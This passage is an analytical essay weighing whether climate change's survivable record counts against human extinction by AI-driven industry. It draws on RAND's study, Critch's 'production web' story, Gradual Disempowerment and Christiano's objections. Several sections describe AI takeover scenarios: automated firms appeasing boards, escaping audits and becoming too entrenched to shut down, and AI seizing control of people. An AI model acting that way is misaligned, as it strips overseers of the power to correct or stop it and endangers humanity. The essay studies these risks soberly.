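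Part of the disagreement is about how to count climate change's contribution to the risk. Suppose the chance that a nuclear war permanently destroys civilisation this century is 10 in 10,000 without further warming and 11 in 10,000 with it. If we classify disasters by their immediate cause, all 11 in 10,000 is nuclear risk and climate change contributes nothing. If we ask how much the risk would fall without the warming, climate change contributes 1 in 10,000. By this second method, nuclear weapons contribute all 11 in 10,000, because abolishing them would remove the whole risk. The two contributions then add up to 12 in 10,000, which is more than the total risk, because the method counts the extra 1 in 10,000 that depends on both warming and weapons twice.

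Classifying dangers by immediate cause avoids double counting, while asking what would change without the warming is better for deciding whether cutting emissions would make people safer. Ord's "risk factor" and Kemp and colleagues' "extinction threat" both belong to the second approach. Halstead also counts indirect effects, so his disagreement with Kemp and colleagues is mainly about how large those effects are. He also thinks people who want to prevent a war between major powers would achieve more by working directly on relations between those countries than by working on climate change.

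A comparison of climate change with AI should use the same method for both. If extinction caused by a war that warming made more likely counts as a climate extinction, then extinction caused by a war that competition over AI made more likely should count as an AI extinction.

### The actuaries' figures

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body whose members estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, produced the best-known recent warning about extreme climate damage with the University of Exeter. Two researchers who co-wrote *Climate Endgame* also contributed, Kemp as an adviser and the other as an author, so the two works are not independent.

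*Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments accept climate risks no financial regulator would allow. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, while commonly used carbon budgets give only about an even chance of meeting their temperature goals. The report also criticizes economic models for leaving out tipping points, migration and conflict, which it compares to assessing the Titanic's collision with an iceberg without considering that the ship might sink. It recommends starting from the highest estimate of economic loss and lowering it only when evidence shows that it is too high. This is a reasonable way to choose a safety margin, but the resulting figure is not a forecast of the loss.

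The actuaries' most widely reported economic figure is a 50 percent loss of world output between 2070 and 2090. Insurance Journal's *Actuary Group Forecasts Climate Change to Have Massive GDP Hit* (2025) presented this as something the world could face without immediate action. The figure comes from reverse stress testing, in which analysts start from a failure and work out what could cause it. In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, Spratt (2026) examined how the actuaries had reached it in an earlier publication. They had drawn curves linking temperature to economic loss, and the result depended on the temperature at which they assumed the economy would be worth nothing. Other choices gave losses of 30 or 80 percent.

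The actuaries supported their choice by citing insurance leaders who thought most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C. Spratt found that the footnote cited only one insurance executive's remark about basement shops in New York and Mumbai. He also doubts that an economy would stop without insurance, since many households and small businesses already manage without it.

The actuaries' figures for deaths have even less evidence to support them. An appendix to *Planetary Solvency* contains a table for rating dangers from "limited" to "extreme". The extreme row lists more than 4 billion deaths in one column and 3°C of warming by 2050 in another. The row below lists more than 2 billion deaths and 2°C. Many readers took this to mean that 3°C would kill 4 billion people. Climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026) reports that the activist Roger Hallam helped to found a campaign called 4 Billion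 Dead because of this claim. It also reports that Hallam says a British court accepted the claim as an agreed fact in a trial of climate protesters.

Trust and colleagues describe the table as "not a prediction or central scenario". They explain that catastrophic warming need not mean immediate catastrophic deaths, so readers should not treat the columns as cause and effect. Elsewhere they decline to assess mortality, because so little research exists. One of them told climatetippingpoints.info that the death figures were not based on any specific scientific analysis.

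Each row of the actuaries' table gives the same percentage for deaths as for economic losses, and Spratt suspects that the actuaries copied the economic figures across. The death figures may instead come from the scale in *Climate Endgame*, which Trust and colleagues say they adapted. Its thresholds for decimation and global catastrophe, 10 and 25 percent of humanity, also appear in the table. But in *Climate Endgame* they only define categories of disaster, and Kemp has confirmed that the paper doesn't forecast deaths.

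Spratt's criticism carries extra weight because he expects 3°C of warming to be disastrous. He calculates that 2 billion deaths by 2040, when he thinks warming will reach 2°C, would mean about 130 million a year, which he finds "simply not credible". He instead describes a rule that other researchers drew from a review of published studies: burning 1,000 tons of carbon causes about one early death. Extending this rule to 3°C gives between 450 million and 4.5 billion deaths. That estimate depends on deaths rising in proportion to emissions, which may not hold in a much hotter world. The deaths could also be spread over a very long period.

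*Planetary Solvency* also relied on a study that has since been retracted. Central banks had used it to project a 15 percent loss of world output by 2050. In December 2025, the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that its researchers had withdrawn the study after two published critiques and would submit a new version. The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. The retraction doesn't affect the 50 percent figure, which came from the actuaries' earlier work.

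The actuaries' next publication, *Parasol Lost*, which the University of Exeter (2026) announced, is about how fast the planet will warm. It warns that the climate may be more sensitive than many modellers assume, and that air pollution has been hiding about 0.5°C of warming, which will emerge as the air gets cleaner. If so, dangerous temperatures will arrive sooner, but we still won't know how many people they would kill.

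### Research that could settle more of it

Kemp et al. and Burgess et al. agree that scientists should study catastrophic outcomes and that the highest emissions paths are unlikely. Neither group argues that extinction is probable. Both lack evidence about how societies would behave under severe climate stress.

Kemp and colleagues propose adapting the complex models built to understand the 2007 and 2008 financial crisis. Researchers would feed in a standard set of disasters and see where shortages, export bans or state failures followed. Kemp and colleagues also want the IPCC to produce a special report on catastrophic climate change. The website climatetippingpoints.info calls for several teams to estimate deaths using different methods, to see whether their results converge. These estimates would have to include people's efforts to adapt, which existing models of deaths rarely do.

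Failed harvests are probably the best place to start, because they are the first step in both the famine scenario that worries Kemp and colleagues and the war scenario that Halstead modelled. Researchers could test their models on past food crises in which governments banned exports. If simulated harvest failures in several major exporting countries caused terrible hunger but no wider breakdown, the low estimates of indirect risk would be easier to trust. Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 would be hard to defend if the simulations often ended in the collapse of a nuclear-armed state.

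## The view that a survivable precedent counts against extinction by AI-driven industry

Sceptics who doubt that AI-driven industry would cause human extinction start from the fact that hardly anyone on either side of the dispute about extreme warming predicts that it will kill everyone. People have run large industries for about two centuries with little coordination between firms or countries, and those industries have poisoned rivers and city air, thinned the ozone layer and heated the planet. The harm has been vast, but the world's population has grown about eightfold in that time. Sceptics therefore want evidence specific to AI-driven industry before they accept that it would kill everyone.

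This is a base-rate argument, which starts from how often something has happened in similar cases and requires special evidence for expecting a different result. It puts the burden of proof on people who predict extinction, but doesn't show that extinction is impossible. Soares put the burden on people who expect machines to transform the world safely. The two demands don't conflict as much as they seem to, since someone can expect enormous changes and still ask what would kill the last few million people.

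### How hard it is to kill everyone

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on it, explained the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

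They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. Even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon, they thought some people would most likely survive, partly because there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. They judged disease a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. If an AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people would move, to the poles if necessary.

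However, the team found that an actor deliberately altering the climate with something much more powerful than carbon dioxide could in principle leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. This weakens the sceptical argument a little, because the limited supply of fossil fuel restricts how far carbon dioxide can heat the planet, but not everything else industry could do to the climate.

In a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team nevertheless concluded that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". In the climate scenario, this is because the actor would have to hide its actions from human observers, and only someone with a terrible purpose would do that.

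That reasoning assumes that people who noticed the damage could stop it. In Critch's story about competing AI-run firms, people can see what is happening but have lost the power to prevent it. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. AI-driven industry would control physical systems and need few people, and if people were powerless, it would not need persuasion or concealment. It would lack the objective, but the fear is that it could do lethal damage without it. RAND's scenarios all involve an actor trying to kill everyone, so they are poor evidence about whether industry could do so as a side effect.

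The report also cautions that extinction could follow even if the first disaster left enough people to continue the species, because a much smaller population with no working society would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which specialises in extinction risks, replied to RAND the next month in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The organisation objects that a future AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND studied, and that taking control of people is much easier than killing them all. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

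One reader complained that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone, and asked for a concrete example. The reply was that a ruler with full control could order some people to kill the others, as in past genocides, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish the killing.

The reply is right that dispersal and adaptability protect people much less if someone else controls where they may live and what they may do. It shows less about extinction as a side effect, because the Existential Risk Observatory writes that extinction could follow "if desired", which doesn't describe an industry that is merely indifferent to people. A critic of RAND who defends the fear of AI-driven industry still has to explain why indifference would be enough to cause extinction.

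### A separate argument for each step

RAND's team counted only the death of every human as extinction, and a later paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), explains why arguments about AI often fail to establish that outcome. It breaks the route from an AI failure to extinction into steps and argues that each needs its own evidence or theory. Global disruption would not necessarily cause civilisation to collapse, and a collapse would not necessarily cause extinction. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need an "additional mechanism" to kill the survivors, who would be scattered and would depend on infrastructure to different degrees.

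They express the last step as a conditional probability. Let F be some hazardous process involving AI, which may be sudden or gradual, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids extinction if F happens. The chance that F happens and leads to extinction is then

P(F) × (1 − Q).

Suppose there is convincing evidence that AI-driven industry has a 50 percent chance of ruining most of the world's farmland. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.5 percent if Q, the chance that humanity would survive the loss, is 99 percent, and 40 percent if Q is 20 percent. We can't use the evidence about farmland to estimate Q, because it concerns only P(F), the chance that the loss happens.

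People are mistaken when they treat a forecast of billions of deaths from climate change as a forecast of extinction. Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same way, by describing a polluted and overheated world in detail and then adding that everyone dies, without showing why.

But sceptics can misuse the point too, by concluding that Q is high because nobody has shown that it is low. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give any probability of extinction, and they warn that blocking one route to it does not remove the others. Q may also differ between disasters. Survivors can start to recover once a war ends, but an industry that did not need people could go on damaging the land to which survivors had retreated.

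### Estimates that fall under study

Sceptics also point to what researchers found when they examined climate change closely. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised Ord's climate figure, has written a series of essays arguing that longtermists exaggerate existential risks. He started with climate change because it is one of the easiest of these risks to study. Halstead's figure for direct extinction from climate change is at least 100 times lower than Ord's, which supports Thorstad's argument.

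Estimates of warming have fallen in a similar way. In *Climate change and longtermism*, a summary of his report, Halstead says the chance of 6°C of warming on current policy dropped from more than 10 percent to well below 1 percent.

Thorstad worries that evidence about AI is much harder to obtain than evidence about climate change. If people exaggerated the danger from climate change, which thousands of scientists study, they could easily exaggerate one that nobody can observe yet, with fewer findings to correct them. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *David Thorstad*, he said that he does not think existential risk is very high and that the more speculative ideas about it lack the kind of evidence he admires in work on global poverty. He also thinks that lobbying over extinction has done harm by provoking a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules against fraud and fake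 pornography.

The lesson is a useful warning, but it rests on few cases. The chance of 6°C of warming fell partly because of action on emissions, and that part of the fall doesn't show that earlier fears were mistaken. Research can also make a danger look worse, as the discovery of nuclear winter did for nuclear war.

Someone who expects more research to lower an estimate should lower it now by as much as they expect it to fall. But a single hundredfold drop between two analysts, who weren't estimating quite the same outcome, is a poor guide to how large that reduction should be. Thorstad's argument is a reason to distrust a confident high estimate for AI-driven industry, but it doesn't justify a low one.

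### What counting past harms can prove

Could the industrial record itself supply a low estimate? A simple test is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If an event has occurred k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next trial at

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that every possible value of the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, was equally likely before any trials, and that the chance is the same in every trial.

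We might count five large industrial harms that people have survived: leaded petrol, acid rain, chemicals that destroy ozone, long-lasting pesticides, and global warming so far. None caused extinction, so k is 0 and n is 5. The chance that the next such harm kills everyone is then 1/7, or about 14 percent. We would need 998 survived harms to get the chance down to 1 in 1,000, and 999,998 to get it down to 1 in 1,000,000.

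The 14 percent figure resembles some current estimates for AI only by coincidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction. These are personal judgements about AI in general, while the 14 percent comes from counting unrelated kinds of pollution.

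The 14 percent is not a sensible estimate either, because it changes with the way we count.

| What we count as a trial | Trials survived | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A major industrial harm | 5 | 14% from the next harm |
| A century of industry | 2 | 25% over the next century |
| A year of industry | 200 | 33% over the next century |

All three figures are high because the rule starts from a chance of one half. Before leaded petrol went on sale, the rule would have given a 50% chance that it would kill everyone, though anyone who knew any chemistry would have started with a lower figure.

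If we start instead from a chance of 1 in 1,000, one standard version of the calculation lowers it only to 1 in 1,005 after five survivals. The record hardly matters in that case. Nearly all of the reassurance comes from the low starting estimate, which was based on knowledge of how poisons spread, how much heat a gas can trap and how people live. A sceptic who gives a tiny probability for AI-driven industry must be relying on knowledge of that kind, even if they don't say so.

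A longer record of survival can be much stronger evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) discusses Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's calculation that if natural events had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of lasting the 200,000 years it has. Our survival is therefore excellent evidence that the natural risk is lower.

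The same yearly risk from industry would have left people with a 98.6 percent chance of surviving the past 200 years, so our survival is almost no evidence against it. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 13 percent. Our survival therefore gives us some reason to doubt that the risk from industry has been that high, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 a century from a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

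### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Even this modest use of the record faces an objection. If industry had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so people who look back always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works out what this means for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and huge volcanic eruptions. Its example can be pictured as a thousand planets, each with a 50 percent chance of an enormous eruption in a given period. Each eruption has only a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors.

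1. About 500 planets have an eruption, and 450 of those lose all their inhabitants.
2. The other 500 have no eruption, so 550 inhabited planets remain.
3. Only 50 of these 550, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past.

The real chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. If eruptions were always fatal, survivors would find none in their records. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people systematically underestimate the chance of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

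Other writers have extended the idea. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this fallacy leads people to underestimate future crises, especially severe ones. *A Pin and a Balloon* applies the idea to global warming, arguing that Earth may have kept a livable atmosphere for billions of years by luck, and that fairly small human actions could push it into a moist greenhouse. If so, past hot periods are less reassuring than they seem, because no one would be alive to study them on a planet whose oceans had boiled away.

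Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the objection is mistaken. He agrees that survivors tend to have seen unusually few disasters for any given level of danger. But survival is also evidence that the danger was low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the people on a planet look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, neither of which killed everyone. They know that nine in ten eruptions do. They want to know whether the true rate is 1 in 11 per period, which matches their records, or 1 in 2, which would mean the selection effect has misled them.

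| What they know | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody suffered a fatal eruption in 22 periods | 1 in 11 | About 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions occurred, given that none was fatal | 1 in 2 | About 15 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 1 in 11 | About 5,000 to 1 |

If the rate were 1 in 2, survivors should expect to find about two eruptions, but the planet would have had only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of having any survivors. People who worry about the selection effect look at the second row of the table but overlook the first.

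A defender of the objection might answer that the people on the planet could only have observed survival. Thomas replies with a story about two observers. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill has been watching Earth from Mars, which is in no danger. She could have seen Earth die, so nobody disputes that its survival is evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she does about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which seems to have no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

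Thomas also explains why the objection seems so convincing. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten living centenarians anyway. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. He thinks our position is not exactly like either case, so we can't settle the matter by comparing ourselves to the first.

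Thomas's argument relies on an assumption about how to reason when you are unsure which person you are, and he expects some philosophers to reject it. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues against a related reply, which treats a person's own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Thomas's argument doesn't need that premise, and the story of Jack and Jill seems persuasive without it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an informal essay, also concludes that simple estimates from the historical record are probably sound, but it acknowledges that it may have missed something because so many clever people accept the selection effect.

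The objection does not apply to part of the industrial record. A disaster that killed half of humanity would leave billions of people to write about it, so a lack of witnesses cannot explain why no side effect of industry has cut the world's population by even a tenth. If industrial harms were often severe enough to threaten extinction, we would expect some of them to have fallen short of it and left evidence of terrible damage.

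So the selection effect probably weakens the sceptical argument only a little. The short record weakens it more, and Thomas's reply can't fix that problem. He himself notes that we have little evidence when a catastrophe would come from a new technology.

### Which belief the record should lower

Applying Laplace's rule to AI-driven industry assumes that it is another trial of the same kind as past industries. People who fear it deny this, because those industries needed human workers and customers. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show how much this disagreement matters. For each possibility, we multiply how strongly we believed it beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if it were true. We then divide each result by their total, so that the new beliefs add up to 100 percent.

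The starting beliefs below are invented for illustration. The evidence is two centuries of industry without an extinction.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of surviving two centuries | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any large uncoordinated industry kills everyone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Only industry that does not need people kills everyone | 10% | 100% | 10% | 11.0% |
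| Neither does | 80% | 100% | 80% | 87.9% |

Belief that uncoordinated industry in general kills everyone falls by a factor of nine. Belief that AI-driven industry would do so falls much less, from 20 percent to about 12 percent, because it would be lethal under either of the first two possibilities. Survival so far is very little evidence against the second possibility, because people have never lived alongside an industry that could run without them.

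The result depends on the assumptions, and changing them can favor either side. If lethal damage usually takes longer than two centuries, survival so far is weaker evidence. Raising the chance of survival in the first row from 10 to 50 percent puts the probability that AI-driven industry would be lethal at about 16 percent. That change seems fair for anyone who thinks the worst of climate change is still to come.

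Sceptics can answer that the record is some evidence about industry without people. Humanity's survival shows that the planet can withstand a lot of damage and that people are hard to kill, and both facts would still matter if machines ran the factories. If Earth were fragile enough for machine industry to destroy it easily, human industry would probably have come closer to doing so. If we therefore give the second possibility only a 70 percent chance of producing the record we have, the probability that AI-driven industry would be lethal falls to about 9 percent, less than half its starting value.

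The starting beliefs matter more than any of these adjustments. Under the table's assumptions, someone who assigns a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of the first two possibilities ends up with about a 1 in 900 chance that AI-driven industry would kill everyone, while someone who starts with 1 in 10 for each ends up with about 1 in 8. These two people can agree on every fact about two centuries of pollution and still differ about a hundredfold. To narrow that gap, they would need to find out why human industry has stopped short of lethal damage and whether the same causes would limit the damage from AI-driven industry.

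## The view that climate change shows the mechanism but not the limit

People who fear AI-driven industry argue that human industry has stopped short of lethal damage because every factory, mine and power station so far has needed living people to run it and buy what it makes, and those people could object when the damage got bad enough. On this view, climate change shows that many actors can knowingly damage a shared planet for decades. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and emissions are heading for a record this year. But the damage may have stayed survivable for reasons that would disappear in an economy that runs without people, and the sceptics' base-rate argument depends on those reasons still applying.

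### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes how this could happen through a story of competing firms. He calls the network of firms at the centre of the story the "production web".

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
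2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, including directing staff. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the rest feel strong pressure to automate.
3. Automated firms strike deals faster than firms run by people. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep going without buying anything from outside the group.
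4. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.
6. Even board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are too well defended, and too important to daily life, for anyone to shut them down.
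7. The firms no longer need to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air gradually run out. Machines can do without these things, but people cannot, and humanity dies out.

Critch also tells versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or in which banks automate to keep up. In the fastest version, a company releases bargaining software on the first day, and factories that build more factories are spreading across the Earth early in the second year. Every version ends the same way, because automating gives a competitive advantage no matter who goes first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler hurries to catch up.

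The story describes how people lose control in much more detail than how they die. Their deaths get a single sentence, which does not explain what would use up the oxygen. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon, the high estimate of recoverable fossil fuel, would consume about 8 trillion tonnes of oxygen, less than 1 percent of what the air holds. An industry that suffocated everyone would have to do something very different from what human industry does now.

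Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story, adding damage to the climate and leaving the ending open. In their best case, people shut down the production web and then live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst case, people and the automated firms go to war, or humanity dies before it can organise a defence.

They also point out that some natural systems already produce and consume without human involvement and harm people as a side effect. An algal bloom, for example, lives on sunlight and material from the sea, and its toxins can poison swimmers. They cite fossil fuels as an example of an industry that has become hard to control. People built that industry, but oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places, and governments now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

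### Critch's estimate

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all three. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

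This was in addition to a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with broadly human-level abilities and die as a result. Together, these leave a 15 percent chance of survival. By his estimates, if humanity gets through the first danger (a 65 percent chance), the chance of extinction by the gradual route is 50/65, or about 77 percent.

His main reason is that he expects some people to accept it. He uses the word "successionism" for the attitude that machines may replace humanity, even within our lifetimes. Some successionists think humanity deserves to die out, and others see AI systems as humanity's children. He also includes people who care more about their own short-term goals, and compares them to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate machines taking over the economy, and to gain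 power from it until they die too.

Critch divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and a human economy, which includes farming, health care and education. He fears the machine economy will grow while the human economy declines. Making AI obedient would not prevent this, because obedient AI would also carry out the wishes of an owner who wants AI to replace humanity. He hopes strong industries devoted to human needs would lobby for humanity's survival, and he co-founded a health care company partly for that reason.

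His evidence for successionism comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, are comfortable with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. That is disturbing if true, but people may say such things in conversation and act very differently when their own families are in danger.

Critch's 50 percent estimate includes deaths in war, and much of it depends on people who foresee extinction and go along with it. In the production web story, nobody needs to want or accept extinction. On Critch's own view, then, the chance that industry causes extinction purely by accident, by making the Earth uninhabitable, must be lower than 50 percent, though he does not estimate how much lower.

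### When a difference between two cases matters

Critch's case depends on the differences between AI-driven industry and the industries people have survived. Any two industries differ in many respects, so we need a way to tell which differences matter.

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. The conclusion is never certain, and some similarities support it much better than others. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a test in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She listed the matching features of the two cases in parallel columns, so that each row shows how similar the cases are and each column shows how the features of one case are connected. On her account, a similarity supports the conclusion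 only if the feature is causally connected to the outcome, and the argument fails if the cases differ in something essential to that connection.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, developed this approach. In his version, someone arguing from an analogy must first explain what produced the outcome in the familiar case, then check that nothing in the new case would prevent the same explanation from applying. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formula exists for judging analogies, so the test still requires knowledge of the subject.

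Suppose engineers copy a suspension bridge that has carried lorries safely for fifty years. The old bridge's record is just as reassuring if they paint the new one a different colour, but much less reassuring if they use thinner cables, because the cables hold up the road.

A safety barrier that no lorry has ever hit did nothing to produce the fifty safe years, so a copy without it should do just as well in ordinary use. But the first time a lorry skids, the lack of a barrier could be fatal. Some constraints on human industry are like the cables, and others are like the barrier.

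### Which brakes would survive

An industry that killed most of its workers and customers would shrink, and so would the damage it did. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence on people has always limited how badly societies can treat them. States and economies have done terrible things, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

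Like the barrier, industry's need for workers and buyers does not explain why climate change has been survivable so far, because warming has not killed nearly enough people to slow industry down. But that need is a good reason to expect that human industry would stop before the last person died. If billions were dying, most mines and power stations would close, although the carbon dioxide already in the air would remain for centuries. AI-driven industry would have no such limit if machines did the work and automated firms bought the products.

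Firms still depend heavily on people to do the work and buy the products. Early in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 percent and consumer spending at around 70 percent, and described both as stable.

A factory owner who lives downwind of the factory has a personal reason to install filters. This motive works fairly well for smoke and poisons that act quickly and nearby, but it has done little to slow climate change, because each owner suffers only a tiny share of the damage from their own emissions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and such an owner would not need clean air or water. Losing the motive would hardly affect the comparison with carbon dioxide, but it would matter more for the pollution that owners have had reason to control.

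Public pressure, through voters and courts, is at least a partial limit on environmental harm. Climate policies have helped to lower projected warming, and courts and regulators have forced firms to clean up many other kinds of pollution.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to think this brake would weaken. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI firms would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, but automated forces might not. In one of Critch's scenarios, countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Courts are little help there, because they judge firms under competition law largely by whether consumers benefit, and goods are cheaper than ever.

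Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later destroyed threshing machines, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, because their institutions differ so much.

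These are good reasons to doubt that people would go extinct without resisting, but weaker reasons to expect their resistance to succeed. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and he predicts serious conflict over AI, which could itself do great harm.

Differences between countries help only with some kinds of damage. A country that kept automated industry out could protect its own farmland and rivers, and one such refuge might be enough to prevent extinction. But it could not protect itself from a gas that spreads around the globe, or from a powerful neighbour that wanted its land.

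The clearest limit on climate change is the supply of fuel. The amount of recoverable coal, oil and gas limits how much carbon dioxide people can put into the air, and the low estimates of direct extinction risk depend heavily on that limit. An AI-driven industry could run on sunlight or nuclear power and keep growing after the coal ran out. It would then stop adding carbon dioxide from fuel, which would remove the known harm as well as the limit on it. The climate record therefore gives little guidance about how much damage such an industry could do, and we would have to work out its limits separately.

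People could probably survive extreme warming because they would still control some land cool enough to live on and farm. That land would help people survive rather than restrain industry, but Hesse's test applies to it too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food unaffordable even as the economy boomed. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

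If so, people could die out on a planet whose air and temperature still suited them. Kulveit and colleagues say this loss of power could plausibly lead to extinction, but they do not estimate how likely that is. They mostly describe people losing access to a habitable world, which is a different danger from the world becoming uninhabitable. Still, evidence about how much heat people can survive is less reassuring if they no longer control where they live.

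### Whether owners would let it happen

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users want, challenged Critch in the discussion under the 2021 post. He asked why any firm would aim to maximise production for its own sake if the machines served the firms' shareholders. He argued that shareholders need food and oxygen, so a manager that worked for them would secure these when they ran short, just as it would secure steel or electricity.

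Critch replied that boards would loosen their control one step at a time. At first an automated chief executive would check its decisions with the board. The checks would slow the firm down, so the board would tell it to skip them, even after a warning that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all firms slowed down, but none would slow down alone.

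Christiano thought this was simply a case of badly built AI. A system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while leading them to their deaths is a central example of what his field is trying to prevent. He also doubted that competition would force firms to abandon people, because keeping people alive would cost little in a far richer economy.

Suppose one group reinvests 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the group's wealth grows about 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so its share of the world's wealth falls by about a third. Christiano's rough figure was a half, but either way the group could still afford a great deal of land and clean water.

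Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried that firms which ignored human needs would gain an early advantage and that others would copy them. He thought firms would find it easier to cooperate on a simple aim such as growth than on a complicated one such as human welfare. Christiano answered that rival firms have little reason to cooperate in that way, since a firm that gave its best ideas to competitors would lose money.

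Christiano's objection seems strong for individual firms, and it is enough to block extinction if it works for even a modest number of owners. But climate change exposes a gap in it, because oil companies have served their shareholders quite faithfully while damaging a climate that those shareholders also need. Each company could truthfully tell its owners that stopping alone would cost them money and barely affect the temperature. Perfectly loyal AI managers could face the same problem with shared air and water.

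Another commenter argued that governments would solve that problem. The United States, its main allies and China dominate the world economy, and they regulate companies and invade countries over much less than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would hear that their own leaders were going to die. The commenter thought the governments would then respond as they have to the danger of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than as they have to climate change.

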